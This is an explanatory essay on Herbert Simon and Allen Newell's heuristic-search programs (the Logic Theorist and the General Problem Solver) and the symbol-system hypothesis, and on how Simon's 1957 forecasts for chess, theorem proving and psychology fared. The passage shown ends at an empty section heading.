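# Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: heuristic search and the forecasts of 1957 and 1960

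## How did the idea of bounded rationality lead to the Logic Theorist?

Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who worked on administration, economics, psychology and computing, and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 1978. Allen Newell, his closest collaborator, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, and later joined Simon in Pittsburgh at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Between 1955 and 1957 they and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, built the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in symbolic logic. The three then built the General Problem Solver, which extended the approach to other kinds of puzzle. In 1957 and 1960 Simon also forecast what machines would be able to do and by when, and people still quote these forecasts when they argue about how soon AI will match human workers. The programs grew out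 of Simon's idea about how people choose, which he had begun to form twenty years earlier while studying playgrounds.

### Choosing without the full list of options

In 1934 and 1935 Simon did a field study of public recreation in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about what the playgrounds were for, but they argued constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. A textbook economist would tell them to shift money until the last dollar spent on either activity did equal good. Simon explained in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that they could not do this because nobody could measure what an extra dollar achieved. Each man instead pursued a goal he could act on. One wanted a green space in a crowded city,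 and the other wanted a place where children played with adult guidance.

Simon's theory of bounded rationality held that real choosers have limited information, time and computing power, and decide by methods suited to those limits. He was arguing against an economic model in which a chooser knows every option, knows or can compute what will follow from each, is certain how he will value those consequences, and can compare them all on a single scale. The idea of bounded rationality runs through Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947), but the name came ten years later, in *Models of Man*, according to the historian of science Daston (2015) in *Simon and the Sirens*.

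Bounded rationality was at first mostly a statement of what people cannot do. In two papers, from 1955 and 1956, Simon supplied a mechanism for how they choose. A person has to search for options, because they are not given in advance, and has some idea of how good an option he ought to find. He takes the first one that meets this standard and stops looking, which Simon called satisficing. With experience, the standard rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are not.

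A house sale illustrates the method's trade-off between effort and price. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the owner takes the first offer of 80 or more. One offer in five is high enough, so the owner examines five on average and sells for an average of 90. An owner who examines 100 offers and can go back to the best one gets about 99, which is nine more for examining, on average, 95 more offers.

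An economist can explain this within the theory of perfect choice. If the owner already has an offer of 80, the next offer will be higher one time in five, and then by 10 on average, so waiting for it is worth 2. If attracting another offer also costs 2, 80 is exactly the best standard to set. Simon knew this, having worked through a version of the house sale himself in the 1950s, and George Stigler later built an influential economic theory of search on the same principle. Simon objected that the owner needs to know the spread of future offers and the cost of each one before he can do the calculation, in a situation that was already too complicated for him. Satisficing needs only a standard and a willingness to revise it. Simon accepted that in a stable world the revised standard might gradually move to the optimal one.

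### From choosing to searching

The house owner cannot influence which offer comes next, but someone looking for a chess move or a proof produces the candidates himself. If he cannot examine them all, his success depends on how he generates them, which he tries first and when he gives up. A theory of choice under these conditions is largely a theory of search, and it can be written as a program.

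Pamela McCorduck writes in *Herbert Simon* that by 1954 Simon had concluded that computer simulation was the best way to understand human decisions, and that he found a partner in Newell, who thought the same. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that Newell had studied with the mathematician George Pólya, whose *How to Solve It* (1945) gives advice on finding proofs. Daston thinks the pair probably got the word "heuristics" from Pólya. According to *Problem-Solving*, Lewis's review of Simon's autobiography, they tried geometry and chess first, and turned to logic when they realised how much those activities depend on perception, which was harder to simulate than anything else.

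*Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) gives the fullest account of the vocabulary and of the program's performance. It describes a problem as a set of possible candidates and a smaller set within it whose members have the property the solver wants. Solving the problem means finding one member of the smaller set. Later writers call the larger set the search space.

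They use two safes to show that a problem's difficulty depends on more than the size of that space. Each safe has a lock with ten dials of ten settings each, which gives ten billion combinations. The first lock responds only to the full combination, so a burglar who tries them in turn needs about five billion trials on average. On the second, each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, so he can solve the dials one at a time, with about five trials per dial, or 50 in all.

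In the 1957 usage, an algorithm is a procedure guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, however much work it takes. A heuristic may solve the problem with little work, but it carries no guarantee. (Programmers today would call both of them algorithms.) Both burglars use algorithms in the 1957 sense. Most problems worth solving offer no clues as dependable as the clicking dials, so a heuristic uses clues that are right often enough to be useful.

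### How the program looked for a proof

The Logic Theorist's problems came from Chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. The chapter concerns whole sentences, written p, q and r, joined by "or", "not" and "implies". It starts from five axioms, such as "(p or p) implies p", and derives sixty-odd theorems. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon judged the problems to be about as hard as those in high-school geometry.

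The rules of logic determine which steps are legal, but not which of the enormous number of legal steps to take. The Logic Theorist therefore worked backward from the theorem it had to prove, using four methods to look for something already known that would yield it.

- Substitution looks for an axiom or proved theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables. The program could also rewrite one connective in terms of another, since "A implies B" means the same as "not-A or B".
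- Detachment looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B is the target. Proving A is then enough, and A becomes a subproblem.
- Forward chaining applies when the target is "a implies c". If the program knows "a implies b", it has only to prove "b implies c".
- Backward chaining starts from the other end. Knowing "b implies c", the program sets itself to prove "a implies b".

All four depend on matching, a routine that tries to make two expressions identical. Matching avoids most trial and error because the target determines the substitutions. To get "r implies (r or r)" from the axiom "p implies (q or p)", the program compares the first variables, finds that r must replace p, and tries nothing else there. Matching is slow, so the program first applied a quicker test. It described each expression by how many levels, distinct variables and places for variables it had, and attempted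 substitution only in theorems whose description resembled the target's. About one theorem in ten passed. The test was a heuristic, because it could pass a useless theorem or reject the one that was needed.

An executive routine tried substitution first, then detachment, then the two kinds of chaining. Whenever a method produced a subproblem, the routine immediately tried to prove it by substitution and, if that failed, added it to a list. After trying every method on the original theorem, it took a subproblem from the list and began again. It stopped when it found a proof or ran out of time, memory or subproblems. Accepting the first proof, however long, was a form of satisficing, because any valid proof met the standard.

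Theorem 2.45 is an example of how the parts work together. It states that "not-(p or q) implies not-p", meaning that if "p or q" is false, then p is false.

1. Substitution fails. No theorem on the list turns into the target directly.
2. Detachment turns up theorem 2.16, "(A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A)". Its right-hand side has the shape of the target, and matching the two puts p for A and "(p or q)" for B.
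3. The left-hand side, with the same replacements, becomes the subproblem "p implies (p or q)".
4. Substitution solves the subproblem at once, because theorem 2.2 is "A implies (A or B)".

These steps, read from the bottom up, are a proof in the style of *Principia*. The search took 12 minutes, a long time for so short a proof, but other theorems also fit the target. Theorem 2.02, "q implies (p implies q)", also has an implication on its right, and detachment from it yields the subproblem "prove not-p", which is hopeless because p can be any sentence, true or false.

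For comparison, Newell, Shaw and Simon described an algorithm for the same task that makes every permitted inference from the axioms, then every permitted inference from the results, and so on, checking each new expression against the theorem to be proved. They named it the British Museum procedure, after the monkeys who would eventually type all the museum's books. They estimated that it would need hundreds of thousands of years to prove the theorems of the chapter. In the 1958 paper they estimated that it would take hundreds or thousands of years to prove individual theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. Both figures are rough extrapolations, but either would mean that the program's success owed little to the computer's speed.

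The British Museum procedure is a weak baseline, though. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the IBM 704 that could take any formula in this branch of logic and print a proof or a disproof. It was an algorithm in the full 1957 sense, and Wang pointed out that his programs proved more theorems than the Logic Theorist in less time. He had chosen a system of logic that suited mechanical work. Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, attributes the difference to their aims, since Wang wanted an efficient way to find proofs, while Newell and Simon wanted to know how people reason from axioms given to them. That seems fair. The comparison with blind search shows only that selective search was vastly better under the rules of *Principia*, and Wang's method was a better way for a machine to do this part of logic.

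### The test on 52 theorems

The first runs used no computer. Simon gave index cards to his wife, his children and some graduate students, and each acted as one component of the program. Newell and Simon published the design in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956) that summer, when they also took it to the Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) describes the program as still a specification at that time and dates the machine proofs to late 1956 and early 1957, though Popular Science calls it the one operational program presented at the workshop. Its title as the first AI program is also questionable, because Arthur Samuel had a checkers program running a couple of years earlier. *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving* (O'Leary, 1991) also records an unpublished program that Martin Davis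 wrote in 1954 to prove theorems in arithmetic.

The main test ran on JOHNNIAC, a RAND computer that carried out about 15,000 operations a second. Newell, Shaw and Simon loaded the axioms and presented the first 52 theorems of Chapter 2 in the order of the book. The program added each theorem it proved to its list of known theorems and could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, 17 of them by substitution alone. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took between one and five minutes, and a few took between 15 and 45. The program failed on 14 theorems, mostly because it ran out of time or memory; on theorem 2.31 it stopped after 23 minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that its methods could not prove one of the 14 and believed the same of another.

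Failures of this kind are hard to interpret, because a program that is not guaranteed to find a proof can fail even when it has no bugs. Shaw later recalled that the worst stage of debugging came when the program had stopped crashing and behaved plausibly, because nobody could tell whether a search had failed because of a bug or without one. Shrager had the same difficulty when he got the program running again from a listing published in 1963. That version, which had been recoded for teaching, proved 16 of the 23 theorems he gave it, in a few seconds on a laptop.

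Histories of AI usually say that the Logic Theorist found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than Whitehead and Russell's, and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected an article naming the program as a co-author. If the program did prove 2.85, it did so on a different occasion from its runs on the first 52 theorems. Those theorems stop in the 2.60s, and 2.85 comes almost at the end of the chapter. History of Information nevertheless reports the proof alongside the 52-theorem result, and Shrager assigns both to the same runs.

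The proof is at least plausible. The theorem says that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p holds or q implies r. Whitehead and Russell proved it in six steps, and Pratt remarks that one can see it is true by considering p true and then p false. But when Pratt asked a mailing list of logicians for the program's actual proof, he had found no source for it, and he had conflicting accounts of the journal's reasons for rejecting the paper. In one, the editors objected to the co-author, and in the other, they thought a new proof of an elementary theorem was not worth printing.

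There is better evidence that the program shortened some proof in *Principia*. *Record Detail for 80426* (2011), in the Russell Archives' catalogue BRACERS, lists a letter from Simon to Russell dated September 9, 1957, which enclosed the paper on the 52-theorem test. In the extract reprinted by the Portal Site for Russellian in Japan, in *プリンキピア・マテマティカ 対 コンピュータ*, Simon reported that the machine had needed less than five minutes to find "a beautifully simple proof to replace a far more complex one", but he gave no theorem number there. Russell replied that he was delighted. Lewis finds the reply sardonic and thinks Simon missed the tone. The program very probably did improve on *Principia* once, but the claim that the theorem was 2.85 rests on later retellings.

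A one-step proof took the Logic Theorist between 500 and 1,500 basic operations, and a two-step proof took between 3,000 and 50,000. The geometric mean of the second range is about fourteen times that of the first. The work grows this quickly because each subproblem can produce many others, and the program has to search a good part of them before it finds the one that helps.

Having earlier theorems to draw on sped up some of the program's proofs and slowed others. With all the earlier theorems on its list, the program proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only the axioms it found no proof, and with the axioms and theorem 2.03 it took three steps and 15 minutes. For theorem 2.48, however, the full list gave the program so many unproductive paths to search that the proof took about 45 minutes. When Newell, Shaw and Simon cut the list to the axioms and theorem 2.16, the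 time fell by two thirds. More knowledge can shorten a proof, but it also gives the program more to search through, so it helps only if the program can pick out the relevant part.

Newell, Shaw and Simon concluded that any given set of heuristics takes a program up to a "plateau". The program can solve problems below that level fairly quickly. Above it, the work required increases so steeply that more time or a faster machine adds few further proofs. If each further step takes fourteen times as much work, a computer ten times as fast would not gain even one step. The program needed new heuristics to get past the plateau.

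## How did heuristic search become a general theory of intelligence?

The Logic Theorist's heuristics applied only to logic, so improving them would only have produced a better logic program. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that separated the search method from the facts about any one subject. GPS never became very general, but the ideas behind it grew into a theory of what any intelligent system must be, whether a person or a machine.

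### Finding a difference and reducing it

GPS works with objects, such as logical expressions, and with operators that change one object into another. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes three types of goal.

- To transform object A into object B, the program compares the two. If they differ, it sets itself the goal of reducing the difference, and then of transforming the result into B.
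- To reduce a difference, it looks in a table that lists the operators relevant to each kind of difference. It picks one and sets itself the goal of applying it.
- To apply an operator to A, it checks whether A has the form that the operator requires. If not, the mismatch is a new difference to reduce.

In means-ends analysis, a problem solver compares the present state with the goal, then chooses an operation known to reduce the difference. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car will not start, so the parent now has to deal with the battery.

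Newell's guide follows the program through a short problem in logic, turning R·(not-P implies Q) into (Q or P)·R, where the dot means "and".

| Current expression | Difference found | Rule chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R·(not-P implies Q) | Position: R is on the left and belongs on the right | "A and B" becomes "B and A" | (not-P implies Q)·R |
| (not-P implies Q)·R | Connective: the left part has "implies" where the goal has "or" | "A implies B" becomes "not-A or B" | (P or Q)·R |
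| (P or Q)·R | Position: P and Q are in the wrong order in the left part | "A or B" becomes "B or A" | (Q or P)·R |

At the first step, the table listed two versions of the swapping rule, one for "or" and one for "and". GPS rejected the "or" version because the expression's main connective was "and". At the second step, the rule produced "not-not-P", which GPS reduced to P. Before working on each new difference, GPS also checked a ranking of differences by difficulty. A wrong connective inside one part ranked as easier than a wrong position in the whole expression, so GPS went ahead. It solved the problem with ten goals and no wrong turns.

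*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces another trace of the same problem, taken from Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. This trace has 16 goals. Three of the extra six are for matching expressions to rules, and the other three come from a false start. GPS tried a rule that did not fit an expression containing "implies". Making it fit would have meant removing a difference at least as hard as the one GPS was already working on, so the program dropped the rule and tried the next.

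The ranking stops the program from replacing a problem with a harder one, but some problems can be solved only by moving away from the goal for a while. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. In every solution, two people come back on one of the return trips. A program that measured progress only by the number of people across would avoid that trip.

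### What people had to supply

The core of GPS contained nothing specific to logic or river-crossing puzzles. For each kind of task, a programmer wrote what Newell called a task environment, which included the operators, a routine that compared two objects and named the difference between them, a ranking of the differences, and a table linking differences to operators. In the 1963 version, the core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and the logic environment another 2,100. The only other finished environment was for the river-crossing puzzle missionaries and cannibals.

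The core used a label such as "position" only to look up entries in the ranking and the table, and had no information about what the label meant. The programmer had already worked out which features of a problem mattered, which were hard to change and what would change them. GPS could not do this work itself, although it is a large part of solving a problem.

Newell showed how much work it took to fit a subject to the program by planning an environment for trigonometric identities, which he chose because they were so similar to logic. Simplifying expressions, such as turning x + x into 2x, had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. The programmer also had to decide whether a minus sign joined two terms or belonged to one, and the choice affected several other parts of the program. Sums with any number of terms were harder still, because the rules assumed a fixed structure. Newell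 expected chess to be much harder to fit, although *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* lists chess among the program's uses.

George Ernst and Newell tested the program's range in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They gave a revised version eleven kinds of task:

- puzzles: missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, water jugs, three coins, a father and his sons crossing a river, a monkey reaching for bananas, and the Königsberg bridges, which has no solution
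- symbolic work: integration, proofs in predicate logic, parsing sentences, and continuing a series of letters

GPS covered an unusual range of problems for one program, but the individual problems were small. In 1961, James Slagle's specialised program SAINT had already solved most of a set of calculus questions from MIT examinations. GPS traded power for breadth, and people still had to analyse each task before it could start.

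### Comparing the program with people

Newell and Simon also meant GPS as a theory of human thought. They asked people to think aloud while solving problems and compared the transcripts with the program's trace. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), Newell and Simon said that many of the program's basic mechanisms came from studying such transcripts.

The comparison was detailed enough to expose errors in the theory. In logic experiments, the results of earlier steps stayed on a blackboard, and people went back to them. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, people moved physical pieces and often remembered only the starting position, the present one and the one just before it. Newell therefore wrote a different top-level routine for that puzzle that worked only from the current position. People also had a characteristic way of checking whether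 a position was legal, which was to look only at the left bank and the bank the boat was heading for. When these were the same bank, they could miss an illegal position on the other. Newell built this incomplete check into the program too.

But he also wrote several versions of the routine that compared expressions, to fit different people's transcripts. Because he could adjust the program this much, a close match shows that it can describe a person's steps, but is weaker evidence that everyone shares one mechanism. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) argues that the method lacked a systematic way to combine data from many people, and that the search for general strategies failed. Newell and Simon's approach nevertheless dominated the psychology of problem solving for more than three decades.

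### The ant on the beach

If different people need different programs, a general theory has to explain where the differences come from. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969), Simon (1996) looked for the answer mostly outside the solver. He describes an ant crossing a beach along an irregular path that is hard to describe. The ant has only a rough sense of where home is and a few ways of getting round obstacles, so the complexity of its path comes from the surface of the beach. Another small creature with the same home might take much the same path, even if its body worked quite differently.

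Simon proposed that people, too, are fairly simple, and that their behaviour looks complex because their surroundings are. He limited the claim in two ways. He would discuss only thinking, though he believed the claim held for the whole person, and he would count most of what a person remembers as part of the environment. The second limit narrows the claim considerably, because much of what separates a chess master from a beginner is in memory, which Simon's definition places outside the person.

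Simon drew his evidence from puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. A computer that took a tenth of a second to test each one would need about 100 hours to try them all (Simon wrote ten). Assigning one letter at a time, and abandoning a set of assignments as soon as it produces a contradiction, cuts the search to 68 branches.

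A solver who starts with the most restricted columns hardly needs to search. D is 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries into the next column, which makes R odd. The leftmost column shows that R is greater than 5. In another column, O plus E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and T is already 0. Since E is 9, R must be 7. Similar reasoning gives A and L and leaves only a few combinations to try.

Simon argued that once a solver has chosen one of these strategies, the structure of the puzzle determines the steps. An observer could learn which strategy a person used and how much the person could hold in mind, but almost nothing about neurons. Simon used this argument to justify studying thought with computers.

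The book applies the same idea to design, by which Simon meant working out how things ought to be, in medicine and business as well as engineering. He treated design as a satisficing search in which the designer must also decide where to spend effort. In an example he took from Marvin Manheim's work on choosing highway routes, a planner first compares broad bands of land, then works out detailed routes only within the promising ones.

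### The two hypotheses

Newell and Simon stated the theory in its most general form in their Turing lecture, published in March 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns called symbols, expressions made of symbols, and processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. The system interprets an expression that designates a process by carrying out that process. For example, a file's name designates a program if a computer can use the name to find the program, and the computer interprets the name when it runs the program.

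The physical symbol system hypothesis reads: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." The claims of necessity and sufficiency need different evidence.

- Necessity: any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. One clear exception would refute this.
- Sufficiency: any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised so as to show general intelligence. This is much harder to refute, because a critic can always be told that a failed program was too small or badly organised.

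Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour with the same scope as human action, suited to the system's ends and adapted to its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

Newell and Simon cited twenty years of programs as evidence of sufficiency. They admitted that few performed at expert level, and named Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, as the best-known exceptions. Programs that had to see, hear or move about performed far below people. They based the case for necessity on symbolic models of human thought and the lack of any rival theory specific enough to test. They compared the hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, which remains valuable although germs do not cause every disease. The comparison fits the hypothesis better as a guide to research than as a claim of necessity, because any exception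 would refute that claim.

According to the heuristic search hypothesis, the "solutions to problems are represented as symbol structures", and a physical symbol system "exercises its intelligence in problem solving by search", that is, by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution.

On this view, intelligence consists in keeping the search small. A competent solver of the equation AX + B = CX + D has only one sensible choice at each step, first subtracting CX, then subtracting B, then dividing. Newell and Simon counted this as search too, although it never branches. They also estimated that a chess master recognises about 50,000 patterns, which suggest good moves directly and so replace much of the search. These cases make the hypothesis hard to test, because almost any step-by-step solution fits it. The hypothesis is more definite as advice to look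 for the knowledge that makes a search small.

### Does the right behaviour require understanding?

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is the best-known attack on the idea that symbol processing is enough for a mind. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

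Searle allows that the answers are perfect, so his example does not contradict a claim about intelligent action. It does count against another of Newell and Simon's claims, which Searle discussed, that computers have the same kind of cognition as people. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, defended Newell and Simon in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* (2007) by returning to their definition. Designation requires a connection between symbols and objects, so the hypothesis covers systems with sensors and limbs, and critics who describe the symbols as meaningless marks overlook this requirement. Searle had already considered such a robot and replied that its cameras would only send more symbols into the room. The two sides still disagree about understanding, but sufficiency, as Newell and Simon defined it, does not depend on who is right.

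### Can a system be intelligent without symbols?

Rodney Brooks of MIT more directly challenged the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system. He argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that a robot should respond to the world through its sensors instead of consulting a symbolic description of it. His laboratory's robots worked in simple layers, each connecting what the robot sensed to what it did. One, named Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans.

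Brooks's robots behave much like Simon's ant, and the 1996 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* cites Brooks's 1986 design in its chapter on the ant. Both men thought that a simple creature could produce complex behaviour by reacting to a complex environment. Brooks hoped to build up to human intelligence in this way, but collecting cans is not general intelligent action, so his robots did not refute Newell and Simon's claim that such action requires a physical symbol system.

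Neural networks were a more serious rival. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs, including many that were not in its training data. The network did not store a rule such as "add -ed" as an expression. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They argued that a network would have this ability reliably only if it implemented a symbol-processing system. Nilsson accepted that intelligent systems might also need non-symbolic processes, but he knew of no system that reasoned, used language or made complex plans with non-symbolic processes alone.

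Large language models are the obvious candidates for such a system. They are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and nobody writes their knowledge into them as rules. A generally intelligent one would support sufficiency in a literal sense, because it would show that a digital computer, which Newell and Simon regarded as a close relative of their symbol systems, can be organised to be intelligent. It would not support the method they expected to use, in which people work out the symbols, differences and operators in advance.

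Whether it would refute the necessity claim depends on how the network works internally. Yukang Yang, Declan Campbell and colleagues looked for symbol processing in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models patterns of arbitrary items, such as one in which the third item repeats the first. Early parts of the network converted the items into something like variables, middle parts continued the pattern using those variables, and later parts retrieved the item that belonged in the answer. This resembles how the Logic Theorist matched expressions, except that the network had learned to do it. If such mechanisms account for most of a model's reasoning, the necessity claim could survive, with the symbol processing coming from training rather than from a programmer.

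Thomas Griffiths, Brenden Lake and colleagues drew a different conclusion in *Whither Symbols in the Era of Advanced Neural Networks?* (2025). They argue that people's ability to combine ideas in new ways and learn quickly, once leading evidence that human thought is symbolic, is now weaker evidence because modern networks have similar abilities. They add that the networks learn largely from text and code, which people produced using symbolic systems. Taylor Webb is an author of both papers, and the findings are compatible, since a network may learn to process symbols for some tasks without anyone having to build them in.

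The mechanisms found so far are also narrower than Newell and Simon's definition, which requires that a symbol can designate any expression and that expressions last until the system changes them. A language model comes closer to meeting both conditions when it works with text outside the network. The steps it writes down remain available to it, a file name gives it access to a file, and it can write a program and have a computer run it. Anyone assessing whether a symbol system is necessary for intelligence therefore has to specify whether the intelligent system is the network alone or the network with its notes and tools.

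In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models from early 2025 on the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle, which closely resemble tasks given to GPS. The models' accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew, and giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, which weakens that part of the test, and the results apply only to models of that period. The Tower of Hanoi result is still informative because it shows how well the models could follow a stored procedure exactly, which Newell and Simon called interpretation. The models could describe the procedure much more reliably than they could carry it out by writing each move, whereas a short conventional program carries it out without error.

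## What did Simon predict in 1957 and 1960, and what happened?

On November 14, 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. His audience used mathematics to plan things like production schedules and stock levels. The published text, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), carries a note that the content was joint work.

### The address to the operations researchers

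The blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from the address. Simon told his listeners that their methods worked on well-structured problems, which people can state explicitly in numbers and solve with known, practical computations. Most executive decisions, he said, were closer to ill-structured problems. The important variables might be words, as when a manager drafts a sick-leave policy. The goal might be too vague to measure, as with the quality of a school system. Or there might be no workable algorithm, which he thought was true of most practical problems. Operations research had therefore done more for the production-scheduling clerk than for the board of directors.

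Simon argued that heuristic programs were about to change this, though he warned that successful examples were "still very few". He mentioned the Logic Theorist and a program by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen that learned to tell an O from an A. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played fairly good checkers, and several could play chess at a basic level. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that "a competent judge" had told him was aesthetically interesting. All these tasks except composing music had a clear test of success. They were ill-structured only because they lacked a practical algorithm, and none involved a goal as vague as a good school system.

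On this evidence Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years, which put the deadline in November 1967.

1. A computer would hold the world chess championship, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

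Conversable Economist's copy of the fourth forecast stops after "qualitative statements". Without the missing words, the forecast could hardly fail, because so many psychological theories are qualitative statements of some kind. Sullivan (1997) gives all four forecasts in full in a mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*.

Simon then said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", words that the mathematician Richard Bellman called irresponsible. Simon added that in a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date for this, so it is a mistake to add it to his ten-year predictions and conclude that he forecast human-level AI by 1967.

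### Chess

No program came close to the world championship by 1967. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that collects failed AI predictions, puts the strongest programs of 1968 well below master level. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what else is known. Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT did beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI who had pointed out that a ten-year-old beat Simon and Newell's program, but Dreyfus did not play at master level. In 1973 the chess player David Levy doubted that any program would earn the title of International Master before the end of the century. He could still beat a leading program in the late 1970s, although the match unnerved him, as Afflictor recounts in *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course*. The forecast was wrong despite its condition about the rules, because no computer would have won the championship in 1967 even if the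 rules had let it enter.

IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, twice. Kasparov won in February 1996 by four games to two, as Horgan reported in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Deep Blue won the second match in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. The championship was not at stake, but Kasparov was also the highest-rated player in the world, so it is reasonable to say that the forecast came true then, about thirty years late. Simon had said in Stewart's *Omni Interview* (1994) that he was "off by a factor of four" and that the job would take 40 years instead of ten, a revised forecast that was almost exactly right.

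Simon had hoped a chess program would win in a different way from Deep Blue. In the 1960s he and George Baylor wrote MATER, a program that looked for checkmates. It considered only forceful moves and never examined more than 100 possibilities, yet it found most of the celebrated combinations in chess books, some of them about eight moves deep. Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes it had for an average move. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, as saying that it was not an AI project at all and that it played "through sheer speed of calculation".

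*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two separate commentaries on the match. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculation, which he put at 200 million positions a second, twice the rate that Simon and Toshinori Munakata gave. Simon and Munakata disagreed and credited chess knowledge. They pointed out that the machine's speed had only doubled between the two matches. At each turn it had to follow up four or five moves on average, so looking one turn further ahead took four or five times as much work. Doubling the speed therefore let it look at most half a turn further ahead. Yet the grandmasters who watched the second match saw a different kind of player. Simon and Munakata thought the improvement came from a large library of openings, better judgment of what a piece was worth in a particular kind of position, and deep searches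 along a few selected lines.

This explains well why Deep Blue was better in 1997 than in 1996, but it does not show that the machine could have won without searching billions of positions. Simon and Munakata themselves estimated that people almost never examine more than 1,000 branches before a move, and they accepted that IBM had not set out to imitate a person. Gobet recalled in his obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, that the result had both pleased and disappointed Simon, because the machine had relied mostly on brute force.

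### An important new theorem

The second forecast requires a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. The Logic Theorist proved theorems that were already decades old, so they do not count. Three later results are stronger candidates.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced all possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements and had a computer check each one. The theorem was famous, but mathematicians had proposed it in the nineteenth century, and Appel and Haken designed the argument. The result meets the forecast only if a computer that checks the cases in someone else's proof counts as having proved the theorem.

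The second candidate answers Herbert Robbins's question from the 1930s of whether a certain short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that it is. This time the computer found the argument, as the Logic Theorist had done on a much smaller scale. In 1997 Sullivan thought it the closest match he could find, but observed that the program had not discovered the theorem, since Robbins had already supplied the statement. The theorem's importance is also debatable, because some of the century's best mathematicians had worked on the problem but few other results depended on the answer.

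The Unique Games Conjecture, which dates from 2002 and which OpenAI's AI proved in October 2026, is undoubtedly important. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof contains a completely new construction.

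People had written this statement too, so a strict reader could still say that the computer did not discover the theorem. But in the address Simon described the Logic Theorist as discovering proofs, and he called finding a proof the creative part of mathematics. If he meant discovery in that sense, the forecast has come true, 59 years after its deadline.

Simon told Stewart in 1994 that the theorem forecast had come true on time, but he did not name a theorem. His version of the forecast was also easier to meet than the original. As he remembered it, a computer had only to prove "a significant mathematical theorem", which did not have to be new.

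### Music and psychology

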